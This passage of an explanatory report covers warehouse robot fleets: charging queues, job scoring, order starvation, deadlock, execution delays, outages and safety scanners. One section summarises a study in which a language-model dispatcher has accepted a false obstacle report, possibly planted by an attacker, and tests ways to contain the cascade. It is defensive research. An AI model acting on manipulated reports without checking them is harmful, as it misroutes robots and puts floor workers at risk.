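With either method, 40 chargers would be busy every minute of the day, so any delay would push back the next robot. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated fleets of two to six robots and found average waits for a charger of about 20 to 487 minutes. The longest wait occurred with the larger battery, because robots charged to full and occupied the charger for longer. With two fast chargers, the average waits for four and six robots fell to between 3 and 21 minutes.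 A buyer who wants to shorten the queue should therefore consider the number and power of the chargers before paying for bigger batteries.

### Scoring the next job

Once the fleet manager knows which robots have enough charge, it has to match them with jobs. A common way is to give every possible pairing of robot and job a score and choose the highest. A simple score for the invented site might add and subtract points as follows:

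- **Urgency:** 60 points minus the number of minutes until the deadline.
- **Distance:** minus 1 point for every 10 metres to the pickup point.
- **Battery:** plus 1 point for every 10 points of charge left after the job.
- **Station load:** minus 5 points for every robot already queuing at the destination.

Suppose robot 114 can take either of two jobs. Job A is due in 20 minutes, but it is 150 metres away, three robots are queuing at its destination, and it would leave the battery at 45%. Its score is 40 − 15 + 4.5 − 15 = 14.5. Job B isn't due for 45 minutes, but it is 20 metres away, has no queue, and would leave the battery at 48%. Its score is 15 − 2 + 4.8 − 0 = 17.8, so the robot takes job B even though it is less urgent. If two of the queuing robots had already left, job A would have scored 24.5 and the robot would have taken it instead.

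The supervisor can check this arithmetic, but the weights are harder to justify. The reason for counting one queuing robot as much as 50 metres of driving isn't in the formula, and a small change in either number can reverse the choice.

A site could assign loads to vehicles by distance alone. *Testing and classifying vehicle dispatching rules in three real-world settings* compared several rules in simulation models of three companies, and those based on distance gave the shortest average waits in all three. They also gave a high maximum wait, because a load in a remote corner is seldom the nearest one to any vehicle. The best overall rule was based on distance but gave more priority to any load that had waited longer than a set time.

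### Orders that never reach the front

An order can wait indefinitely if higher-ranked ones keep arriving. This is called starvation, and it can happen well before a site runs out of capacity. Third Bit's *Priority Starvation* (2026) gives standard formulas for a queue with two classes. Let x be the share of capacity that urgent loads use, y the share that ordinary loads use, and R the average time left on whatever is already under way when a load arrives. Then:

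- average wait of an urgent load = R ÷ (1 − x)
- average wait of an ordinary load = R ÷ ((1 − x)(1 − x − y))

Third Bit puts the ratio of the two waits at 1 ÷ (1 − x), but dividing one formula by the other gives 1 ÷ (1 − x − y). The ratio therefore depends on the total load, x + y, not just the urgent load, x.

Suppose a goods lift makes one trip a minute, carries one load per trip, and always takes urgent loads first. Loads arrive at random, including six ordinary ones each hour.

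| Urgent loads per hour | Average wait, urgent | Average wait, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 48 | 2.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 53 | 4.2 minutes | 4 hours 13 minutes |
| 54 | 4.9 to 5 minutes | No limit |

At 54 urgent loads an hour, the lift is working at full capacity, and the average wait for ordinary loads keeps growing until the rush ends. Urgent loads still get through in about five minutes, so someone who monitored only those would not notice the problem.

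The solution is to raise a load's score while it waits. Suppose urgent loads start with 50 points and ordinary ones with 30, and every load gains a point a minute. An ordinary load then outranks any urgent load that arrives more than 20 minutes after it. At 53 urgent loads an hour, only about 18 arrive in time to overtake it. *A delay dependent queue discipline* (Kleinrock, 1964) analyses a version in which every load starts at zero and gains priority at a rate set for its class. The operator can change these rates to adjust how long each class waits relative to the others.

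Rising scores redistribute waiting time but don't add capacity. If the lift with 53 urgent loads an hour took everything in order of arrival, loads would wait about 30 minutes on average. Shortening the four-hour wait for ordinary loads means making urgent ones wait longer than four minutes. When more than 60 loads an hour arrive, the backlog grows under any ranking, and a person has to turn some away or find another lift.

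Wagenblatt saw starvation in his simulations of a method in which robots bid for each job according to the extra travel it would cause and the length of their whole route. New jobs could keep pushing an old one to the end of a robot's route, so it might never get done. When he added a penalty for lateness to the bids, a fleet of six robots on a small factory layout completed 11,977 of 13,195 jobs, compared with 8,144 without it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the penalty made no difference in one version of his storage warehouse and he ran most of his scenarios only once.

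His results also suggest that a supervisor should watch the age of the oldest open job. In a simulated cross-docking warehouse, where goods are sorted and sent straight out again, a method that let robots trade jobs had about half as many open jobs as a simple earliest-deadline rule. But its total lateness eventually exceeded that of the simple rule, because it kept putting off some jobs. A supervisor who tracked only the number of open jobs would have thought the trading method was better, and would have needed the age of the oldest job to see the problem.

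*Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (2026) proves that its method finishes every job, but the proof assumes that new jobs eventually stop arriving. It therefore doesn't cover a warehouse that runs around the clock, where jobs keep coming in.

### Rewarding the wrong result

The fleet's overall goal can also cause starvation. Suppose the invented site measures deliveries per hour and has 160 robots working at any time. Short jobs take 4 minutes and long ones take 12. On a busy day, 2,400 short orders and 200 long ones arrive every hour. The fleet can make 2,400 deliveries an hour if it does only the short jobs. If it did the 200 long jobs, it would have time for only 1,800 short ones, and the total would fall to 2,000. Software that maximized deliveries per hour, as the site had asked, would therefore leave the long orders unfilled.

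Measuring the share of orders delivered on time creates a different problem, because the fleet scores better by leaving an order that has missed its deadline and delivering one that can still be on time. Adding up the minutes of lateness removes this incentive, because the total grows with every minute an order is late. But a total can still hide unfairness. *SOAR* (2026), a trained system that allocates orders and schedules robots together, is designed to minimise total fulfilment time. In such a total, one order that waits ten hours counts the same as 600 orders that wait a minute each. Preventing such long waits requires a separate limit on the longest wait and a rule about who may change priorities.

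Electronics360's *Orchestrating the autonomous warehouse* (2026) describes similar failures in trained dispatchers. Too large a penalty on travel makes the software ignore urgent orders that are far away, and too much weight on speed sends several robots into the same aisle. The article names no site where either happened. All the evidence on starvation and badly chosen fleet goals appears to come from simulation and general reasoning, not from published cases in working warehouses. Such cases may not be rare, though, because operators have little reason to publish them.

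Software given the right goal can still learn a bad policy. Bischoff and colleagues wanted short service times, so they rewarded one of their models for a short average service time. It was the worst policy they tested, at 4,898 seconds per order, compared with 589 for a model whose reward also counted waiting orders and free robots. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed during training and never recovered, because the average service time gave the model too little information about which charging decisions had helped.

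### Robots that change their own batteries

Swapping batteries avoids most of the time a robot spends at a charger. Warehouses have done this for years. *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025) reports a comparison by Zou and colleagues in which swapping gave higher throughput than plug-in charging but often cost more. A newer development is a humanoid robot that swaps the battery itself.

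The Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, carries two batteries. Edwards (2025), in *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery*, reports that one battery powers about two hours of walking or four hours of standing. The robot then walks to a charging station, puts the empty battery in a slot and fits a fresh one, while the other battery keeps it running. UBTECH says the swap takes no more than three minutes. Ngo (2025), in *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries*, reports that the company showed the swap in a demonstration video. UBTECH's product page gives no success rate, and MixNews notes that the robot still needs people for maintenance and repair.

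If the three-minute figure is right, a robot that walks all the time would lose about 2% of its day to exchanges, while robots at the invented site spend 20% charging. The site would still need chargers for the removed batteries. A fleet of 200 such robots would make nearly 100 exchanges an hour, so if each battery took an hour to recharge, nearly 100 would be charging at any moment. Robots that all started full would also need fresh batteries at the same time, so they could end up waiting for charged batteries instead of chargers.

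Battery exchange gives the supervisor a stock of batteries to monitor and a physical task that can fail. If 1% of exchanges failed, she would have about one failure to deal with every hour, possibly with a battery out of its slot, which also matters for fire safety. UBTECH says the robot chooses between exchanging and recharging according to the priority of its tasks. A mistake in the priorities could therefore affect its power supply as well as its work. The supervisor would need a record of each choice and the priority behind it to tell which of the two was wrong.

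## Jams, deadlocks and errors that spread

Robots share floor space, so a problem with one soon affects others. Most of these problems look alike on the supervisor's screen, where they appear as a cluster of robots that aren't delivering anything. The supervisor needs to tell them apart because congestion clears by itself, while deadlock and livelock usually don't.

### Congestion, deadlock and livelock

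Robots in congestion move slowly but still get through. If ten robots line up in a single lane at a packing station that takes 20 seconds per robot, the last one waits three minutes for the nine ahead of it. The queue shrinks when robots arrive more than 20 seconds apart. According to *DeepFleet*, a burst of demand for particular drop-off points can cause congestion on Amazon's parcel-sorting floors, while on its storage floors the shelving leaves robots less room to move.

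Waiting doesn't resolve a deadlock. For example, if robot A is driving east and robot B is driving west in a lane one robot wide, they stop when they meet because each needs the space the other occupies. Any robots that drove in behind them are stuck too.

Robots in a livelock keep moving but get no work done. For example, two robots might meet on the north side of a corridor two robots wide, each following a rule to change sides when something blocks its way. They both move to the south side, meet again, and both move back. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) describes two storage machines that need the same shelf location and keep retreating to let each other in.

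Software can detect some livelocks from the robots' movements. *db-LaCAM* (2025) describes a planner that flags a robot when its estimated distance to the goal keeps rising and falling by turns. The planner then considers a wider range of movements, so that one robot is more likely to step sideways. This test would miss some cases, because, as Müller points out, robots can also go through one avoidance manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier state. A cruder sign is that the robots in an area are moving but have stopped finishing jobs. (If the robots are finishing jobs but one order never gets its turn, the problem is starvation, and the cause is the ranking of orders, not the traffic.)

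### Four conditions for deadlock

Computer scientists met deadlock before warehouse operators did, in programs that compete for the same memory and devices. In 1971 Coffman and colleagues identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, and Müller applies them to warehouses:

- **Exclusive use.** Only one robot can occupy a position at a time.
- **Holding while waiting.** A robot keeps its position while it waits for the next one.
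- **No forced release.** Nothing makes a robot give up its position before it can move on.
- **Circular waiting.** A waits for B and B waits for A, or a longer chain of waiting robots leads back to where it began.

All four hold for A and B in the narrow lane. Removing any one of them prevents the deadlock.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | What happens in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| One-way lanes | Circular waiting | B has to use another lane, so it never meets A head-on |
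| Parking bays | Holding while waiting | B waits in a bay beside the lane, where it takes up no space that A needs |
| Forced back-up | No forced release | The fleet manager makes B reverse out |
| Central replanning | Circular waiting | The fleet manager changes the routes or the order of passage so that A no longer waits for B |

Exclusive use is the hardest deadlock condition to remove, because two robots can't occupy the same space. A second lane gives them more room.

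Each remedy has limits. One-way lanes prevent head-on meetings, but four of them around a block of shelves form a ring, and if robots fill it, each may be waiting for the one in front. A parking bay helps only if it is free. Forced back-up needs empty floor behind the robot, so if others have queued behind B, the last in the queue has to reverse first. Central replanning works best before the robots meet. Once A and B are face to face, any new plan has to force one of them to back up.

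A fleet manager can also keep two-way lanes and check each claim before granting it. Müller describes the banker's algorithm, a method by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that grants a request only if there is still some order in which every robot can finish. In the narrow lane, robot A could enter, but robot B would have to wait outside, because no order of moves would get both through once they were in the lane together. The site can still use the lane in both directions, but robots spend more time waiting.

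If deadlocks are rare, some sites may reasonably decide not to build a system to prevent them, because it can be cheaper to have the maintenance team restart a vehicle now and then. Computer scientists call this approach the ostrich algorithm. The danger is that deadlocks may become more common as the fleet grows, and nobody will have prepared for them.

Müller also trained models to handle deadlocks in simulation. The models did better than fixed rules on complex, crowded layouts, but the rules remained competitive and needed less computing on simple layouts or where robots had plenty of room. A site with plenty of room therefore has little reason to replace rules that its staff can read.

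### When a robot falls behind the plan

A plan with no collisions or deadlocks can still lead to both, because it assumes that every robot keeps to schedule. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) explains why real robots don't. A robot covers three metres faster in one movement than in three separate ones, a heavy shelf slows its acceleration, and items fall from shelves into its path. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Amazon Robotics. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) adds two other causes, communication delays and variation in how robots' controllers carry out a command.

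A small delay is enough to cause a deadlock in the dead-end lane used earlier to explain routing. Positions 1, 2 and 3 run inwards from the mouth, M. Robots A and B have to come out, and robot C, waiting outside at W, has to go in. In the timetable, B leaves M at step 4, just as C enters it.

Suppose B's wheels slip at position 2 and it loses two steps. At step 4 it has only reached position 1, but C keeps to the schedule and enters M. B now needs M, and C needs position 1. Their sensors prevent a collision, but the robots are deadlocked. This happened because C reached M before B had come out, even though every position on both routes was correct.

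### Fixing the order instead of the time

The remedy is to keep the order in which robots pass each point and ignore the planned times. Hönig and colleagues do this with an action dependency graph, which software can build from any finished plan. Each item in the graph is one action, such as moving forward one position, turning or picking up a shelf. Arrows connect each robot's actions in sequence, and also connect the actions of different robots wherever one robot enters a position that another has to leave first. An action can start only when the other robots' actions with arrows leading to it are complete and the robot's own earlier actions are either complete or already in its queue.

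The three robots in the dead-end lane need only four rules between them, since these imply all the others:

1. B may enter position 2 when A has left it.
2. B may enter position 1 when A has left it.
3. B may enter M when A has left it.
4. C may enter M when B has left it.

If B slips at position 2, C now stays at W until B reports that it has left M. C arrives late, but it doesn't trap B. If A slips instead, B waits behind A, and C waits for B.

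This takes little communication, because a robot reports each action it finishes and doesn't have to broadcast its position constantly. If no other robot has to move first, the software can also send a robot several actions in advance, so that it drives smoothly instead of stopping at every position. The disadvantage is that the robots must stay farther apart. B can no longer enter a position while A is still leaving it, which adds some delay even when nothing goes wrong.

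The graph can also reveal a deadlock before the robots move. For example, four robots might occupy a square of four positions, each due to move one place clockwise. In the textbook routing problem they can all move at the same instant, but real robots can't synchronise so precisely. Under the graph's rules, each would wait for the one in front, so the arrows form a circle. The software can find and reject this circle during planning.

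*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that robots can carry out a suitable plan safely however late one of them runs, as long as the delay is finite. A robot with a dead motor will never arrive, so no action that depends on its arrival will start. The fleet manager then has to make a new plan, or a person has to move the robot. In Hönig and colleagues' system, a robot that meets an unexpected obstacle stops, clears its queue of actions and notifies the planner.

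Accounts differ on how common the method is. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* says this family of methods is the most widely adopted in real deployments. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* says that planning each route separately with a reservation table is widely used in industry, and argues that the graph is just as robust.

### What one blocked position costs

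When robots must use a crossing in a fixed order, a delay is safe but spreads to other robots. If the first robot is late, the others wait even though the crossing is empty. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) proposes representing the order as a graph whose arrows the software can reverse, so that a punctual robot can go ahead of a late one. Reordering helps only if the robots' routes are still usable, because a different route requires a new plan.

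In *Should I Replan?*, Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026) measured how much time such delays add and how much a new plan saves. They ran 12,000 simulated experiments on four maps with 5 to 25 robots. In each, an obstacle blocked a single position for at least three seconds and then disappeared. The robots' average combined travel time rose from 348 to 368 seconds. Half the runs lost less than 11 seconds, but the worst 5% lost more than 74 seconds, over a fifth of the normal total.

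Replanning at a random moment barely changed the average time, although the planner always found the best plan for the information it had. Replanning saved time in only about 7% of cases and occasionally made things worse. The planner had no information about the obstacle, so a new route might lead straight to it, and robots in the middle of an action had to finish before the new plan could start.

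Zahrádka and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict when replanning would help. It relied mainly on how much time robots had already lost and how much longer others would have to wait as a result. Replanning could have saved at most 5,047 seconds over 3,600 test runs, or about 1.4 seconds per run, and the network captured 94.6% of that. Since an obstacle caused a delay of about 20 seconds on average, even a perfect network would have left most of the delay in place. The network is most useful in the rare bad cases, where one new plan saved up to 200 seconds. On a larger floor, planning might take long enough to reduce that saving.

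### How a false report spreads

A late robot delays only the robots that depend on it, but a false report can change the routes of robots it doesn't concern. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalid and Min, Indiana University, September 2026) examines this kind of cascade in a simulated warehouse where a language model assigns jobs and handles incoming messages about the floor. A false report of obstacles can come from an attack, a corrupted message or an operator's mistake. Khalid and Min assume that the language model has already accepted one, and test ways of limiting the damage.

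The damage spreads through the conventional planner's reservation table. If one robot detours around an obstacle that isn't there, it takes up places that a second robot was going to use. The second robot then has to change its route, even if it was never going near the reported obstacle, and may displace a third. The reservations would shift in the same way without a language model if a person marked the wrong aisle as closed.

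Khalid and Min treat the report as provisional and never write it into the trusted map. A second use of the language model, which doesn't receive the original message, gives each robot one of three roles:

- **Verify.** The robot drives to a spot from which it can see the reported obstacles.
- **Adapt.** The robot takes a detour around them until another robot has checked.
- **Hold.** The robot continues on its existing route. It doesn't stop.

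To decide whether to change a robot's route, the software compares how soon the robot would reach a reported obstacle with how long the slowest inspector needs to get into place. A robot that is still far away can keep its route because the inspectors will check the obstacle before it arrives. If any passing robot sees that the position is free, the software also removes the supposed obstacle and shortens the detours. Reports that affect no robot's route can wait until robots have finished their deliveries.

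The researchers compared this method with four simpler responses to the same report:

- **Believe it.** Every robot treats the reported obstacles as walls and replans.
- **Minimum inspection.** As few robots as possible go to look, and the rest stop until they have finished.
- **Full inspection.** Every robot goes to look before resuming its job.
- **Fixed roles.** The same few robots go to look, while a simple rule tells each of the others to continue, detour or stop. The roles never change afterwards.

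The simulated floor measured 48 by 28 positions, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 robots, and each robot had one load to collect and deliver. There were 15 runs for each combination of fleet size and type of report. The main measure is the containment ratio:

containment = 1 − (extra distance with the method ÷ extra distance when robots believe the report)

Extra distance is how much farther the robots drove than they would have with no report. A score of 1 means no extra distance, 0 means as much as if the robots had believed the report, and a negative score means more than that. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest fleets.

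| Reported obstacles | Robots | Minimum inspection | Full inspection | Fixed roles | Verify, adapt and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single positions on some routes | 3 | −3.89 | −5.14 | −4.06 | 1.00 |
| Single positions on some routes | 12 | −1.16 | −6.56 | −2.37 | 0.96 |
| A line of positions on every route | 3 | −5.49 | −8.90 | −5.47 | −0.65 |
| A line of positions on every route | 12 | −0.05 | −0.47 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
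| A mixture, some of it off the routes | 3 | −16.60 | −22.10 | −16.63 | 0.60 |
| A mixture, some of it off the routes | 12 | −3.87 | −5.42 | −4.26 | 0.95 |

With 12 robots and a mixed report, the method avoided 95% of the extra driving. Minimum inspection caused almost five times as much extra driving as accepting the report. In these tests, checking a claim before doing anything else always led to more driving than accepting the false claim. But when 12 robots accepted the report, they happened to see only 62% to 87% of the reported positions, so the rest of the false information stayed uncorrected.

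The new method's one negative score came with a fleet of three robots, whose routes all crossed reported obstacles. One had to leave its job to inspect, and the other two couldn't make up the lost work. The method also had trouble with reports that access to drop-off points was blocked. Robots that accepted such a report couldn't finish their jobs. Verify, adapt and hold got every load delivered, but with six or nine robots it was slower than minimum inspection, because it didn't send a robot to inspect until the remaining jobs had become impossible.

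The containment ratio makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it ignores time spent waiting and any inspection after the last delivery, and the method deliberately postpones some inspections. However, total completion time also stayed close to normal except when the report sealed drop-off points. A more important limitation is that every reported obstacle was false. If a real pallet were in the way, a robot told to hold might drive up to it and have to rely on its sensors to stop. Khalid and Min leave partly true reports, larger fleets and real robots to future work. They also assume that the language model has accepted the report, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

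### Conditions unlike the training data

An error in software that robots share can affect many of them without spreading from one to another. For example, a model may be trained on traffic patterns that no longer apply after the site moves its shelves or Christmas orders arrive. It will still produce forecasts or rankings, but their format won't show that they have become less reliable.

Amazon has tried to reduce this risk by training its models on varied data. *DeepFleet* uses data from hundreds of warehouses with different layouts and with daily, weekly and seasonal cycles. Its test on unfamiliar floors is good evidence that the models can handle a new layout, but a week of test data is weaker evidence that they can handle peak season.

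Hand-written methods can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, priority-based search failed when the floor became crowded. Testing on an ordinary day may therefore reveal little about how a site's software will perform in the busiest week of the year, whichever kind it uses.

An operator can check whether the model still fits the site by comparing the congestion it forecasts with the delays robots actually cause one another. Suppose the forecasts at the invented site are usually within 3% of the real figure, but are off by 30% one week in November. The model no longer matches conditions on the floor, and the supervisor has a reason to go back to a simpler rule before a jam forms. There seems to be no published case of a working fleet jamming because its trained model couldn't handle a peak season or a new layout, so nobody outside the companies knows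 how common this is.

### One server, one map, one network

Robots can also fail together because they all depend on the same thing. Suppose each of the 200 robots at the invented site is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, two are out of action and the rest can keep working. Suppose instead that the robots never fail, but the server running the fleet manager is down 1% of the time. All 200 robots are then out of action at once for more than 87 hours a year. The average is still two, so a report that gives only average availability would make the two cases look equally reliable.

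An error in a shared map can cause a jam. If someone installs a new rack and doesn't add it to the map, the planner may send every robot on that route towards it. Their sensors should stop them before they hit it, but they will queue in front of it. A backup server with the same map would send robots the same way.

The best-documented failure of a shared system is the outage on 7 December 2021 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which the company's own warehouses depended on. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS outage brought Amazon warehouse operations to a halt* reports that scanners and other equipment stopped working, and that workers couldn't process or ship orders in much of the United States. Amazon confirmed that the outage had affected its logistics but wouldn't say how many warehouses. Business Insider used posts in online forums to list more than a dozen cities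 and regions where workers reported stoppages.

What happened to the robots is less certain. Lawler (2021), in *Amazon outage isn’t just online*, says that automated warehouse robots stood motionless, but the other accounts describe scanners, apps and vans, so the evidence is thin. The claim is plausible, though, because even a robot in perfect condition soon has nothing to do if it receives no new jobs.

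Amazon said that an automated process to increase the capacity of one service in Northern Virginia triggered unexpected behaviour that overwhelmed networking devices (The Washington Times, 2021). The problem began outside the warehouses, and nobody on a warehouse floor could have fixed it. *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (Soper, 2021) reports that the outage also left drivers without routes or packages and vans sitting idle.

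An AWS outage in October 2025 suggests that the dependence has continued. GeekWire reports that Amazon's fulfilment systems run on AWS, and mentions an anonymous worker's online post about spending a ten-hour shift waiting for the system to come back. One post isn't enough to tell how widespread the stoppages were.

A site can keep a local server that takes over when the outside connection fails, but that server needs current copies of the map, orders and reservations, as well as each robot's actual position. If it starts with old reservations, it may assign one robot a position that another already occupies, and the fleet could deadlock as soon as it resumes work.

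### Getting the fleet moving again

Most disturbances cause little delay. In Zahrádka and colleagues' simulations, the typical blocked position added about 11 seconds of travel time across the whole fleet, though the obstacle always went away by itself. However, MIT News says that after congestion or a collision, a company may have to close an entire warehouse for hours while people sort out the problem by hand. The article gives no figures and names no warehouse where this happened. It is about a method for preventing such jams, so MIT News had a reason to stress how bad they can be. An hours-long closure is believable as a worst case, but there is no basis for treating it as the usual result of a jam.

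A closure could last that long because people have to do much of the work one robot at a time. They may need to stop other robots so they can enter the floor. They also have to clear whatever fell, check loads that may have shifted, and move robots that can't reverse on their own. The fleet manager then has to build new reservations from the robots' actual positions. If it releases all the robots at once, many may head for the same aisles, and the supervisor may receive a burst of help requests when she has the least time for them.

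Clearing the backlog after a stoppage can take much longer than getting the robots moving again. The hypothetical site normally does 1,200 jobs an hour, so a three-hour closure leaves 3,600 jobs undone. If the fleet can work 10% faster than new orders arrive, it clears 120 jobs from the backlog each hour and catches up in 30 hours. If it can work only 5% faster, it needs 60 hours. Amazon's delivery network had the same problem in 2021. A delivery partner told Business Insider that Amazon leaves no room in its vans for packages left over from the day before.

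## Collision protection that does not depend on the planner

A wrong map, a false report or a poor ranking can send a robot down an aisle where somebody is working. The safety controller can still stop the robot, whatever the planning software commands. On most industrial mobile robots, the controller relies on a safety laser scanner to detect people and on the brakes to stop the robot in time.

### The protective field

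The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a flat plane, usually near the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects the light. Engineers mark out an area of that plane in front of the robot, called the protective field. When anything enters the field, the scanner signals the safety controller, which cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The robot stops in the same way for a person, a pallet or another robot, because the system doesn't have to recognise the object.

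The field has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. This is the distance the robot travels before the brakes act, plus the distance it travels while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the combined reaction time of the scanner, controller and brakes, and a is the rate of braking. Suppose a robot at the invented site drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 1.125 metres while braking, or about 1.6 metres in all.

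The field also needs margins. SICK's *Operating Instructions S300 Mini* (2022), the manual for a compact safety scanner, adds 10 centimetres for general measurement error and another 20 if a retro-reflector (which sends light straight back to its source) is within a metre of the field's edge. With both margins, the field for this robot is about 1.9 metres long. Vehicles that sit low to the ground need a further margin, because a scanner usually detects a leg above the foot. SICK's *Operating Instructions outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022) warns that a vehicle with no ground clearance could injure the foot, which sticks out in front of the leg.

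A heavy load can weaken braking. If it halves the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the same robot needs 2.7 metres to stop. The stopping distances in the table do not include margins.

| Speed | Normal braking (1 m/s²) | Weak braking (0.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 2.7 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.6 m | 4.6 m |

A field long enough for full speed would make a slow robot stop for every rack and worker nearby. The scanner therefore stores several fields, and wheel sensors measure the speed so that the scanner can use the right one. SICK warns that a person may already be inside the new field when it becomes active, so the scanner has to switch early enough. Before the robot speeds up, the longer field must be clear.

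Stopping distance depends on the load as well as the speed. If the engineers set the 1.9-metre field for an empty robot and it drove at 1.5 metres per second with the heavy load, it would hit someone standing at the edge of the field at about 0.9 metres per second. To stop in time with the same field, the loaded robot could drive at no more than about 1.1 metres per second.

The site could use the longest field for every trip, or measure the load and choose the field accordingly. If it measures the load, that measurement becomes part of the protection. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on field robots, points out that the whole path from sensor to control output must meet the same safety level. An ordinary message from the fleet manager that the robot is empty therefore isn't enough to justify shortening the field.

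These calculations also assume that the person stands still, whereas SICK's formula for fixed machines assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 2.9 metres in the 1.8 seconds the robot in the example takes to stop. Someone who kept walking towards the robot would therefore reach it while it was still moving. The field protects someone standing in the way, but a walking person has to notice the robot and stop. The field also gives little protection to someone who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, because the scanner can't detect anyone behind the rack. The only remedy in that case is for the robot to slow down near blind corners.

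Sites sometimes set the scanner fields incorrectly. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study of scanners on transport vehicles by the German statutory accident insurers, found that users often ignored the manufacturer's margins or poorly understood how scanners work. The study is old and gives no count of the errors. But such an error can matter even when all the equipment is working, and a site that copies its settings from robot to robot will repeat the error across the fleet.

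### Performance levels

Even a field of the right size is useless if the scanner or the brakes don't respond. Standards grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to IDEC, which makes industrial controls, the level depends on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, so a scanner fault that stops the robot doesn't count as one.

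*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what goes into the rating:

- **Category:** how the parts are arranged, including whether there is a second channel in case the first fails.
- **Mean time to dangerous failure:** how long a channel runs on average before it fails dangerously.
- **Diagnostic coverage:** the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect.
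- **Common-cause resistance:** how well the design prevents one cause, such as overheating, from disabling both channels.

If a channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, self-checks that catch 90% of these failures in time leave only one in a million hours.

Safety laser scanners are commonly rated at level d, which allows one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. If each of the 200 robots at the invented site runs 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 1.2 million hours a year. The table shows how many failures each level would allow.

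| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 12 to 120 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 3.6 to 12 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.012 to 0.12 |

At level d, the fleet could have between one dangerous failure in about eight years and one every ten months. These rates are calculated rather than observed in real warehouses. They cover only one safety function, and a robot has others, such as speed monitoring, each with its own permitted failure rate.

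A dangerous failure injures someone only if they are in the robot's path before the fault is found, the navigation software doesn't stop or steer round them, and they don't get out of the way. Suppose a fault stays hidden for eight hours, and a robot needs a safety stop for a person once in every 100 hours of driving. The chance that the robot needs such a stop while the fault is hidden is about 8%. Even at 1.2 failures a year, that would happen about once in ten years, and the navigation software or the person's own reaction might still prevent an injury.

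Although the protection works independently of the planner, the planner also affects this risk because it influences how often robots need a safety stop. If a new routing rule sends robots past a busy packing bench, so that each needs to stop for a person every 10 hours instead of every 100, the chance that a hidden fault coincides with a needed stop rises to about 55%.

The rating also doesn't measure how well a sensor detects objects. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* hypothesizes that the safety level doesn't directly apply to detection algorithms, because the requirements concern functional safety and not performance. A scanner can therefore meet level d and have no faults, but still miss an object it isn't able to detect.

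### What the collision standards cover

Three families of standards apply to robots of this kind, and several have changed recently.

| Standard | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including AGVs and AMRs | 2023, with a revision in draft |
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and the applications and cells built around them | 2025 |
| R15.08, Part 1 | The mobile robot as its manufacturer supplies it | 2020, reaffirmed in 2026 |
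| R15.08, Part 2 | Mobile robots adapted to a particular site, and fleets of them | 2023 |
| R15.08, Part 3 | What the company using the robots has to do | 2026 |

Of these, ISO 3691-4 is the most directly relevant to the robots at the invented site. It covers both automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots (International Organization for Standardization, 2023). The standard sets the performance levels that functions such as person detection and braking must reach, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Updated Edition of ISO 3691-4 Published* (2023), and it applies to operators as well as manufacturers.

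ISO registered a draft revision in April 2026, and BSI published the British version of the draft, *BS EN ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* (2026), on 17 June. There seems to be no final text yet. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) gives the draft's scope, which excludes significant hazards related to the "supervisory function" or to "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as artificial intelligence. ISO's project listing has a different scope text, which contains neither exclusion.

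If the final edition keeps these exclusions, a manufacturer won't be able to cite the standard as evidence that it has dealt with the hazards of a learning system, though the exclusions won't prohibit AI in a fleet. The "supervisory function" probably includes the fleet manager, although the scope doesn't define the term. It is also unclear whether a trained model counts as "self-evolving" if it no longer learns after installation. The draft applies only to machines with at least three wheels that stay stable without power, so it doesn't cover two-legged humanoids.

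ISO 10218 mainly covers robot arms and the cells they work in. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The American National Standards Institute reports that the new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. The US version is R15.06, according to the industry group A3.

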